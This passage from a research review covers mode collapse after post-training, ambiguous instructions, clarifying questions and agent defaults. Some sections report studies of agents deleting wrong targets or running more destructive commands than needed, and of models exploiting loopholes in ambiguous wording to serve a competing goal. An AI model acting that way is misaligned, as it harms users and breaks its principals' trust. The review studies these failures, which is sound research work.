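DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had little left by then. Reinforcement learning removed surprisingly little from either, even though Olmo 3 uses no KL penalty and the theory predicts that equally rewarded answers drift apart in probability without one. But an average over 15 tasks could easily hide such a drift. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct model's variety fell by 37 percentage points during reinforcement learning alone. The RL-Zero models kept nearly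 all of their variety but also learned less, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model.

On contested questions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's variety. The contradiction score fell less, from 1.09 for the base model to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, so the Think model's answers to the same question still tend to contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects different points of view or inconsistency, and their measures don't show which perspectives disappear.

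The measures can also move in opposite directions. In stories by the Think model, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the embedding score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only word sequences would have concluded that post-training more than tripled the stories' variety.

In another test, the Think models had to answer without reasoning first. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that this never restores variety, and their results support that for most tasks, but not for summaries. For Reddit posts, the finished model's embedding score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and for news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got worse. In the news task, the share that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the recovered variety may be mistakes.

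### How much of the loss is the removal of errors

A base model's answers often differ because many of them are wrong, and losing that variety is an improvement. So for six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among the correct answers only. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model, and its last column divides the loss of variety among correct answers by the loss among all answers.

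| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

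On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety came from faulty programs, though the base model solved so few of these problems that its score for correct answers is based on a small sample. On the other tasks, most of the loss remains after incorrect answers are excluded. The paper's text gives the remaining share for MBPP as 38%, but the scores in its table give 62%, so the text seems to have swapped the remaining share with the share due to errors.

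Even this comparison provides little evidence about how models read ambiguous instructions. A GSM8K problem has one right answer, so correct responses differ only in method and phrasing. An IFEval prompt fixes the format but leaves the content open, so its many acceptable responses can all fit one reading.

Counting becomes more reliable when a program can identify each solution. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench from five kinds of problem with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or reaching a number by arithmetic. Its checker reports whether an answer is correct and also which solution it uses. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, their measure of variety is

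$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

which is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. They chose it because the more obvious method, counting the different correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts, mixes variety with accuracy.

In the film request, the number of different correct queries can rise even as a model comes to favor one reading. Suppose a check accepts both queries, and before training the model writes each of them 10% of the time and a faulty query otherwise. Eight attempts then contain an average of 1.14 different correct queries. If after training the model writes the both-genres query 95% of the time and the other correct query 5% of the time, that average rises to 1.34, but the probability that two correct answers differ falls from 50% to 9.5%.

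d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with verifiable rewards, using three algorithms on each of the five kinds of problem. Their measure of variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22. The results support the account of drift in the previous section, this time in a real language model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved one set of graph problems on all 1,024 attempts, but 95.1% of the pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical. Without an earlier checkpoint, that figure can't show how much of the uniformity came from training.

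These solutions are equally good, so a user who needs a valid colouring is no worse off if the model always gives the same one. A check that accepts both film queries would also treat them as equally good, but a user who meant the less common reading would be much worse off if the model always wrote the query for the more common one.

### Models that vary too much

Some models produce more variety than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For a distribution $\pi$ over responses, it is $C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$. The ratio of the model's value to the human value is above 1 if the model's responses vary less than people's and below 1 if they vary more.

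If 60% of people mean the budget to cover both genres and 40% mean only thrillers, two people's intended queries match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A model that gives the both-genres query 98.3% of the time matches itself with probability 0.97, and dividing this by 0.52 gives a ratio of 1.86. A model that splits its answers evenly has a ratio of 0.96, which means it is slightly too varied. A model that gives the both-genres query 40% of the time and the thrillers-only query 60% has a ratio of exactly 1, even though it reverses the shares. A ratio of 1 therefore means that a model has the right amount of variety, but it may still have the wrong mix of readings.

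Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models. On three large surveys, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar the programs were in structure, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were less varied than human programmers and others were more varied. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on enough human responses, the ratios moved closer to 1, whether they had started above or below it.

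A theorem explains why. If $p$ is the distribution of responses in the data and $q$ is the model's distribution, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the divergence on the right, so a model that fits its data closely must also have nearly the same variety as the data. With limited data, a model can end up with more or less variety than the data, as did the small models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on artificial languages. The large loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think models is compatible with a close fit, because a model that closely imitates two teachers also acquires their narrow range.

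### The same wrong interpretation, again and again

Running the generated code comes closer to measuring readings, because it compares the programs' behavior rather than their text. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B for ten programs per task and ran them on the benchmark's test inputs. They counted a task as collapsed if all ten programs behaved identically, and as detrimentally collapsed if all ten also failed the tests.

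One task asks for the maximum value in a list that contains integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the tests expected the largest integer. The task description allows both readings.

With the original prompts, detrimental collapse affected a little over 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Richter and Papadakis then used versions of the same prompts with deliberate gaps or conflicts. The results for GPT-4.1-mini were:

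| Benchmark | Change to the prompts | Original prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Made ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP | Requirements left out | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP | Requirements made contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | Made underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Made underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across the three models, the rate on MBPP rose by a factor of 1.45 to 5.53, so the fivefold increase in the paper's abstract is the top of this range. For GPT-4.1-mini, contradictory prompts increased the rate the most, while ambiguous prompts about doubled it. Contradiction is a different problem from ambiguity because no program can satisfy all the requirements of a contradictory prompt.

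On LiveCodeBench, the changes made almost no difference. Its prompts include sample inputs and outputs, which fill some of the gaps, and its problems are hard enough that models often fail for other reasons. The 32% is therefore a rate of consistent failure and doesn't estimate how often models misread a prompt.

Ten matching programs are also weaker evidence of collapse than they may seem. At 95% confidence, they show only that all other behaviours together have a probability below about 26%. A model that followed a second reading 10% of the time would still produce ten matching programs in about 35% of trials. When Richter and Papadakis drew 25 programs instead of ten, the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks on which Qwen3-32B behaved uniformly dropped from 73.0% to 23.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it dropped only from 59.8% to 52.6%, so drawing more programs does not always reveal a second reading.

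The study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the behaviour. If nearly all the code in a base model's training data makes the same assumption, the base model might repeat it as often as the finished model does.

#### Why agreement does not show that a prompt was clear

Some tools sample several programs and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the prompt needs clarification. Disagreement is useful evidence of this, since incomplete or conflicting prompts made the programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average in the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the prompt is clear, because a policy can settle on one reading for unrelated reasons.

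In the earlier example where raters split 60/40, optimal training at β = 0.1 produced a policy that gives the both-genres query 98.3% of the time. Ten samples from that policy would all agree in 84% of trials, compared with 0.2% before training, when the policy gave each query half the time. Training made the samples agree more often, but the request is no clearer and four in ten people still want the other list.

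Richter and Papadakis tested the consequences in simulated conversations. GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs behaved differently, and another language model, which knew the intended program, answered as the user. For ambiguous MBPP tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below its 75.8% with the original prompts. The share of tasks on which the model settled on a wrong program also rose, from 23.0% before any questions to 48.7% after repeated questions. The model could ask only about differences among its own programs. If all the programs shared a wrong assumption and differed only in a minor case, it asked about that case, and the answer resolved the remaining disagreement without correcting the assumption.

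### When the user states the other view

A model's default reading does less harm if the user can correct it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models can still respond to such corrections after post-training, using disagreements about values. Their main dataset, CDEval, contains 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposing values. The questions cover six value dimensions, such as individual choice against obligations to a group. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side and tested each copy on questions it had not seen.

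They measured three things: which answer the model chose when the prompt named no side, whether it chose the right answer for each side when told to follow that side, and whether it could identify which answer expressed which side. These are the averages over 12 training runs of Llama-3.1:

| | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
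| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The ability to follow either side had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training updates. The effects also carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had excluded from training.

The near-total loss applies to multiple-choice questions, where the model almost never picked the requested option. When it wrote answers in its own words, it could still argue for the untrained side. An AI judge scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full support for the requested side and 4 meant neutral. For instructions to take the untrained side, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still favours the requested side.

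Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 by reinforcement learning against reward models. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the model chose the trained side by default on 92% of questions when the preference data was unanimous, and on 93% when a quarter of the data favoured the other side. A three-to-one majority thus had about the same effect as complete agreement, which is the amplification the theory predicts.

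A 55/45 split produced a weaker default of 70%. The reward models trained on this data typically scored the two answers within 0.01 of each other. If a model starts with no preference, a gap of 0.01 at β = 0.001 should make the favoured answer about 22,000 times as likely as the other. But the reward models favoured the majority's side on only about two thirds of the unseen questions. If optimisation turned each small gap into a firm choice, the default would end up near two thirds, which is close to the observed 70%.

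#### Recovery through recognition

The last column of the table comes from a second round of training, in which the researchers trained the one-sided models only to identify which answer expressed which side. The models regained the ability to follow either side and mostly kept their default. In free text, they followed instructions to take either side slightly better than before any training.

A model may therefore lose the ability to follow a view largely because it no longer recognises what that view implies, and developers may be able to restore the ability without changing the default. The experiment doesn't prove that recognition is the cause, because the recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, which may explain some of the benefit. Some runs also failed in ways the averages don't show. In one of the 12 runs, only 21% of the free-text answers were valid after recognition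 training, and in another the default fell to 35%. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once, so they could not estimate how much the results vary by chance.

Repeating the experiment with political survey questions gave a smaller effect. The ability to follow either side was only 46% at the start, fell to 31% after one-sided training and rose to 66% after recognition training. The training in all these experiments was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary post-training combines many aims. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that their results describe deployed models.

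If the same separation holds for ambiguous wording, a model could keep applying the budget to both genres by default and still switch when a user adds that it applies only to thrillers. Nobody appears to have tested this with readings of an instruction. The ability to switch would help only users who notice that the response follows a reading they did not intend.

### The missing measurement

No study appears to have followed one model from its base version through each stage of post-training and counted how often it gives each reading of ambiguous instructions. The most similar studies measure something else where that count is needed.

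*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares successive checkpoints in the Tülu 3 family of open models. The rate of confident errors rose from 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning to 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model that grows more confident in wrong answers may also be settling on a single reading of each instruction, but the measure doesn't distinguish misreadings from factual mistakes.

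*A²Search* (2025) is closer to the subject because it concerns questions with several valid answers. Base models could produce more than one of these answers, but they tended to lose entropy early in reinforcement learning. Entropy here is the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token, averaged along a response. It would fall if the model dropped a reading, but also if it settled on one phrasing for each answer.

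*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) compared OpenAI models trained with and without human feedback on deliberately ambiguous tasks. This roughly compares models before and after post-training, but it does not separate the stages of post-training, and the models are long out of date.

The materials for a direct test already exist. *AMBROSIA* contains ambiguous database requests with a correct query for each reading, and Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from every stage. Researchers could send each request to each checkpoint several hundred times, run the resulting queries and count how many return the correct result for each reading. With 300 samples, a reading that the model gives 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The base model would be the hardest to test fairly because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Its prompt would need a few worked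 examples, and an example that attaches a phrase like "with a 20M budget" to both nouns could push the model toward the same reading of the film request.

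## Choices models make without telling the user

A model that always returns the same reading of a request may be unable to find the others, or it may be able to list them when asked and still answer as if there were only one. Su and Cardie tested for the second possibility with the 1,000 AmbigQA questions described earlier. They first gave the questions to their ten models and recorded how accurate the answers were and whether each response answered, refused or asked for clarification. In a separate test, they asked the same models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. They ran both tests with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The table shows six of the models.

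| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Asked about ambiguous questions | Same, with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

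Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". When given retrieved passages, eight models asked less often and the other two asked at the same rate.

The false alarms suggest that the models recognised ambiguity less well than the first column implies. Every model except GPT-4 also flagged 30% to 68% of the clear questions, and Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear and ambiguous questions at almost the same rate. The test prompt encouraged this over-flagging by counting a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, periods or contexts, which is true of most short questions. GPT-4o flagged 65% of the rewritten questions, which annotators had worded to leave only one reading. If it had asked for clarification every time it flagged a question, it would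 have asked about 725 of the 1,000, including 263 clear ones. A gap between recognition and behaviour remains, because the better models flagged ambiguous questions 18 to 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, but almost none of that difference showed up in their answers.

Su and Cardie blame this on training that rewards direct answers. Their explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which a reward model ranks a direct answer above a clarifying question, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

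### Newer models still guess first

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in conversations of up to ten turns. They created one simulated user for each reading of each request. The user revealed the intended reading only if the model asked about it or got it wrong. With no hint that the requests were ambiguous, both models usually answered straight away. On AMBROSIA, the source of the film request, 38% of conversations with Claude and 36% with GPT-5.4 contained no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question. On AmbigQA, the figures were 31% and 32%.

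A model that never asks which reading the user meant can hardly do better than these rates. The *AMBROSIA* test has 1,141 requests and 2,689 readings, and a model that answers with one reading satisfies only one simulated user per request, so it can satisfy at most 42% of simulated users. For AmbigQA the ceiling is 31%. The test gives rare readings as much weight as common ones, so it can't measure how often real users would get the wrong answer.

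Telling a model to ask doesn't fix the problem by itself. When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on *AMBROSIA* fell from 0.89 to 0.34 per conversation. But the model began repeating itself about once per conversation, conversations grew from an average of 1.8 turns to 3.3, and the share of clean conversations dropped to 17%. A more careful prompt, refined on transcripts of earlier failures, raised that share to 45%, though some of the transcripts came from the same benchmark. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that search over many steps. Encouraging Claude Opus 4.7 to ask helped it pass more of the intermediate checkpoints but slightly lowered its final accuracy.

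### When the choice becomes an action

An agent is a model that can run commands, edit files or use other software. If it misreads an instruction, it may change something before the user sees any response. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites the CAR-bench benchmark, on which leading models consistently succeed on fewer than half of the tasks that need disambiguation because they act too early.

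In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse coding agents perform when information is missing. They started with 500 GitHub issues, which are bug reports or change requests for real software, each with tests for a correct solution. They used GPT-4o to reduce every issue to a vague summary. Agents then worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full issue and could answer questions. In the last setting, the researchers told the agent in the prompt that details were missing and that it should ask for them.

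All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask questions, with gains of up to 74% over the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text, compared with up to 80% for the Claude 3.5 models, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The model with the 74% gain therefore solved at most about half as many issues from the summary as from the full text (0.89 / 1.74 = 0.51). Vagueness in everyday requests probably reduces the number of issues solved by less, because the summaries were written to be too vague to work from, while naturally vague issues more often keep an error message or a piece of code.

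In a second experiment, agents received either a full issue or a summary and had to decide whether to ask questions. Agents given the neutral prompt were merely allowed to ask, while those given the strong prompt were told that success depended on it.

| Model | Neutral: failed to ask when needed | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask when needed | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
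| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of issue apart and made few errors of either sort. Llama asked about nearly everything under the strong prompt, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves fully described issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. A model can evidently be good at a task without being able to notice that the task is incomplete.

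#### Acting on the wrong thing, or on too much

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions for running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Each task's environment and correct action stayed the same across versions. Agents didn't need approval for individual commands, and a program compared the state of the system before and after they ran.

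An agent crossed a boundary if it acted on the wrong target, for example by deleting a branch the user did not mean, or if it exceeded the necessary scope, for example by using a more destructive command than the task required, even on the right target. Across five combinations of agent software and model, agents crossed at least one boundary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The higher range in the abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

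Vagueness about the target caused the most harm. Among runs where the agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the instruction named the exact object, compared with 75.1% when it used the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". Agents were only slightly more cautious with the vaguest descriptions, acting in 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9% when the target was exact. Vague targets don't explain every error, since agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs with an action even when the target was exact.

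How often an agent asked depended on both the model and the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% in Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking a more obvious option, but they did not test this.

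Users are less likely to notice unclear constraints than an unclear goal, because the model still finishes the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with the goal, context or constraints of each task made either ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

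The 73 points overstate how careless the agents were, because in half of these cases the request omitted the rule and the agent was still judged by it. Huang and colleagues also estimate that the agents' clarifying questions would have prevented few violations. Their estimate changes the result only for runs in which an agent asked a question, so the likely explanation is that agents seldom asked when a constraint was unclear, and an answer might have helped if they had.

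### Requirements nobody wrote down

Programmers often check generated code by running tests, but a test can only check what somebody thought to include. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They took 49 short programming problems, removed some requirements from each description and turned those requirements into hidden tests. The models received the shortened description and one ordinary test. Solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the ordinary test 94.3% of the time, and those by GPT-4.1 92.7%. Among the solutions that passed, an average of 54.5% of Claude's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test. The uncertainty is large because there were so few problems, and the 95% interval for Claude's failure rate runs from 40% to 68%.

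Some of these failures are plausible misunderstandings. For example, one description asked for the unique elements of a list, and the hidden requirement was to sort them. In other cases, no programmer could have avoided the failure. One problem asked for the case of each letter to be swapped and everything else left unchanged, but the hidden test expected a string without letters to be reversed. Code that returned "1234" unchanged followed the description exactly but still counted as a violation. A single person also decided what behaviour was intended. The results therefore show that passing a test can reveal little about unstated requirements, but they don't show that models guess badly half the time.

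For 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Claude, either all of its passing solutions broke a hidden requirement or none did. Comparing several solutions would therefore rarely have revealed a broken requirement, just as samples can all share the same wrong reading of an instruction.

#### How stable the guesses are

A company that builds an application on a language model writes one prompt for thousands of users, so leaving a requirement out of it matters more than leaving one out of a single question. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three applications: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for an application.

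In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements, such as putting a summary at the top, at 70.7%, and only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Developers are also most likely to miss these situational requirements. If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs and the model violates it on half of those, a developer has to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, even if the developer recognises every violation on sight.

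A model that meets an unstated requirement today may stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. For 5.9% of the unstated requirements, the success rate fell by more than 20% from one version to another, almost twice the share for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that is easy to skim. Success rates also varied when other parts of the prompt changed, more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

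Stating every requirement in the prompt would leave the model fewer choices to make, but models struggle to follow long lists. In tests by Yang and colleagues, performance fell by up to 19% as the prompt stated more requirements. They got better results by testing which requirements the model already met and stating mainly the others, which also made prompts 43% shorter. Developers using this method would have to keep testing the unstated requirements in case the model stopped meeting them.

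#### Default technology choices

Coding agents also choose tools that the user never mentioned. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong reports on 2,430 runs in which versions of Claude Code worked on applications. Claude Code chose Vercel in all 86 responses about where to host a JavaScript application. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a database library, all 29 times it had to pick one, although Prisma had been the usual choice earlier. Different wordings of the same requirement led to the same choice about 76% of the time. Ong attributes these defaults mainly to training data, but the runs did not isolate that cause. Ong's firm, Amplifying, sells such measurements to makers of developer tools.

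Context can override even a strong default. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, six programming choices in which both options passed all the tests, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. With no existing code to imitate, all four models preferred the same option for each choice. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. The prompt had told them to follow existing conventions, so the result shows that agents can work out an unstated preference from the code, but not that they would do so unasked.

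Context can also mislead an agent if the user now wants something different. When all the existing code used a different option, two of the agents produced working code with the option the user now wanted in 0 of 60 runs without guidance and 38 of 60 when the prompt included an example. A written rule that took priority over the existing code raised this to 59 of 60. A user can settle an open choice with one sentence, but only if they know it is open.

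### Taking the reading that suits another goal

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a reason to prefer one reading over another, which the models discussed so far lacked. In one experiment, a model had to keep as many gold rings or other objects as possible while also complying with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Giving away a single object technically satisfies both instructions. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. In a separate multiple-choice test, the same model always answered that the user wanted more than one, which shows that it could identify the intended reading.

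A second experiment used sentences with nearly the same structure as the film request. In a card game, a player scored 10 points if a card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. For a black, heart-shaped card with an H, the score depends on where the brackets go:

`(diamond AND white) OR H` is true, so the player gets 10 points.

`diamond AND (white OR H)` is false, so the player gets 90 points.

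In one such case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first arrived at 10 points, then noted that it had been told to get as many points as possible and argued for the second reading. Choi and colleagues ran every case again with the two scores swapped, to distinguish this behaviour from always using the same brackets. A model that always used the same brackets would average 50 on a scale where 100 means always choosing the higher-scoring reading. Stronger models scored above 50 but well below 100.

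The ring experiment is the more convincing of the two. In the card game, most models correctly said that the opponent would want them to score fewer points, but that doesn't show that they knew which brackets the rule's author meant. A version about taxes is harder to interpret, because several models decided that the government would prefer people to pay less. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025. Versions of Qwen trained to reason at length mostly did not exploit the loopholes.

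The experiments explicitly gave each model the competing goal, so they don't show that models look for loopholes on their own. But many deployed assistants are in a similar position because they receive instructions from a company as well as from the user. A shop's assistant told to keep refunds low could respond to a request for "some of my money back" with one dollar. Recognizing ambiguity better would not prevent this and might make it easier.

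### When a default is harmless

There are good reasons to let models fill gaps in instructions. No instruction is complete, and someone who asks for a list of films doesn't want to be questioned about the sort order. Yang and colleagues found that 65% of the requirements in developers' own prompts were things models did without being told. Asking also doesn't guarantee a better result. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous financial questions, ten of twelve models were no more accurate when they could ask as well as search, though seven of the twelve were tested on only 50 questions per setting. And people may stop reading questions that come too often. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission.

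Most of the experiments above also used simulated users, who never lose patience, so researchers could count unnecessary questions but not measure how much those questions bother people.

Whether a guess is better than a question depends on what happens when the guess is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model picks the intended reading and $c$ the cost to the user of answering a question. If the guess is wrong, the user notices in time with probability $v$ and pays $k$ to correct it. Otherwise, the user suffers harm $h$. If a question would settle the matter, guessing is better when

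$$(1-p)\,\left[\,v\,k + (1-v)\,h\,\right] < c$$

A default is harmless when most users would choose it and when it is visible and easy to reverse. Meeting one of these conditions well can make up for meeting another poorly.

Suppose 70% of users want the budget in the film request to apply to both genres. If the list shows each film's budget, the other 30% will notice the mistake, and correcting it takes about as much effort as answering a question. With $v = 1$ and $k = c$, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3c, so the model should guess. Now suppose the list shows only titles and goes into a report. If half of the affected users miss the mistake, and missing it is 20 times as bad for them as answering a question, the expected loss rises to 0.3 × (0.5c + 0.5 × 20c) = 3.15c, and the model should ask.

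The model could also return the same list with one added line saying that it applied the budget to both genres. If 95% of the affected users then noticed the mistake, the expected loss would drop to 0.3 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 20), or about 0.59c, and guessing would again be better than asking. The case for filling gaps is therefore a good reason to avoid constant questions but a weak reason to stay silent, since a short note takes no extra turn. It is less clear how reliably agents provide such notes. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a plan for a study that would measure, among other things, how accurately coding agents tell users about the outside software they add.

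The same conditions separate the defaults in the earlier studies:

| Default | Do most users share it? | Can the user see it? | Is it cheap to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary at the top of an answer | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Identifier returned as a number | Often | Yes, in the code | Yes, until other software depends on it |
| Choice of hosting company | Unknown | Yes, if the developer checks | Less so as the project grows |
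| Guess at which object to delete | No, if several fit | Often only afterwards | Often not |
| Use of data that the user meant to keep off limits | No | Only in the logs | No |

The same hosting company can be a reasonable default for a weekend project and a poor one for a business with a contract elsewhere. Overriding a choice the user has already made is worse. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models replaced the cloud services in existing code without being asked.

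Agents don't yet seem to weigh these conditions. Ji and colleagues wrote half of their instructions so that a mistake would stay contained and the other half so that it would affect a shared or live system. Agents acted in 65.5% of the contained cases and 64.0% of the others. The type of task, however, made a large difference. When a task changed a single object, such as an issue or a file, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the category. For settings that many systems share, such as traffic routing, the figures were 60% and 77%. Ji and colleagues recommend requiring a person's approval for changes to shared systems, and letting agents work alone on the rest, until agents become more cautious when the stakes are higher.

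## Training models to ask the user

A model will learn to ask at the right moments only if asking earns more reward than guessing at those moments during training. Suppose the most likely reading of the film request has probability 0.6, a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and asking a question subtracts $c$. Guessing earns 0.6 on average. Asking earns $1 - c$, provided the user's reply settles which reading they meant and the model then writes the correct query, so asking earns more than guessing when $c$ is below 0.4.

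This holds only if the reward depends on how the conversation ends. If training scores only the first reply, a question gets 0 because it contains no answer, and any guess with some chance of being right does better on average. Suppose GRPO samples eight replies to the request: four correct guesses, three wrong guesses and one question. The average score is 0.5, and the question gets a weight of −1, the same as the wrong guesses. Training would make questions rarer even if they barely inconvenienced the user.

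### Whether raters mark questions down

Preference training has the same weakness when raters see only the next reply. As shown earlier, a clarifying question can lose to a direct answer because the answer fits most raters' reading of the instruction. Raters might also dislike questions in general. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a question, which is an incomplete response.

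*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct figures. In UltraFeedback, a dataset for preference training, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. The preferences in UltraFeedback are synthetic, so the gap is not evidence about human raters. The count also covers all questions, which would include a closing offer of more help.

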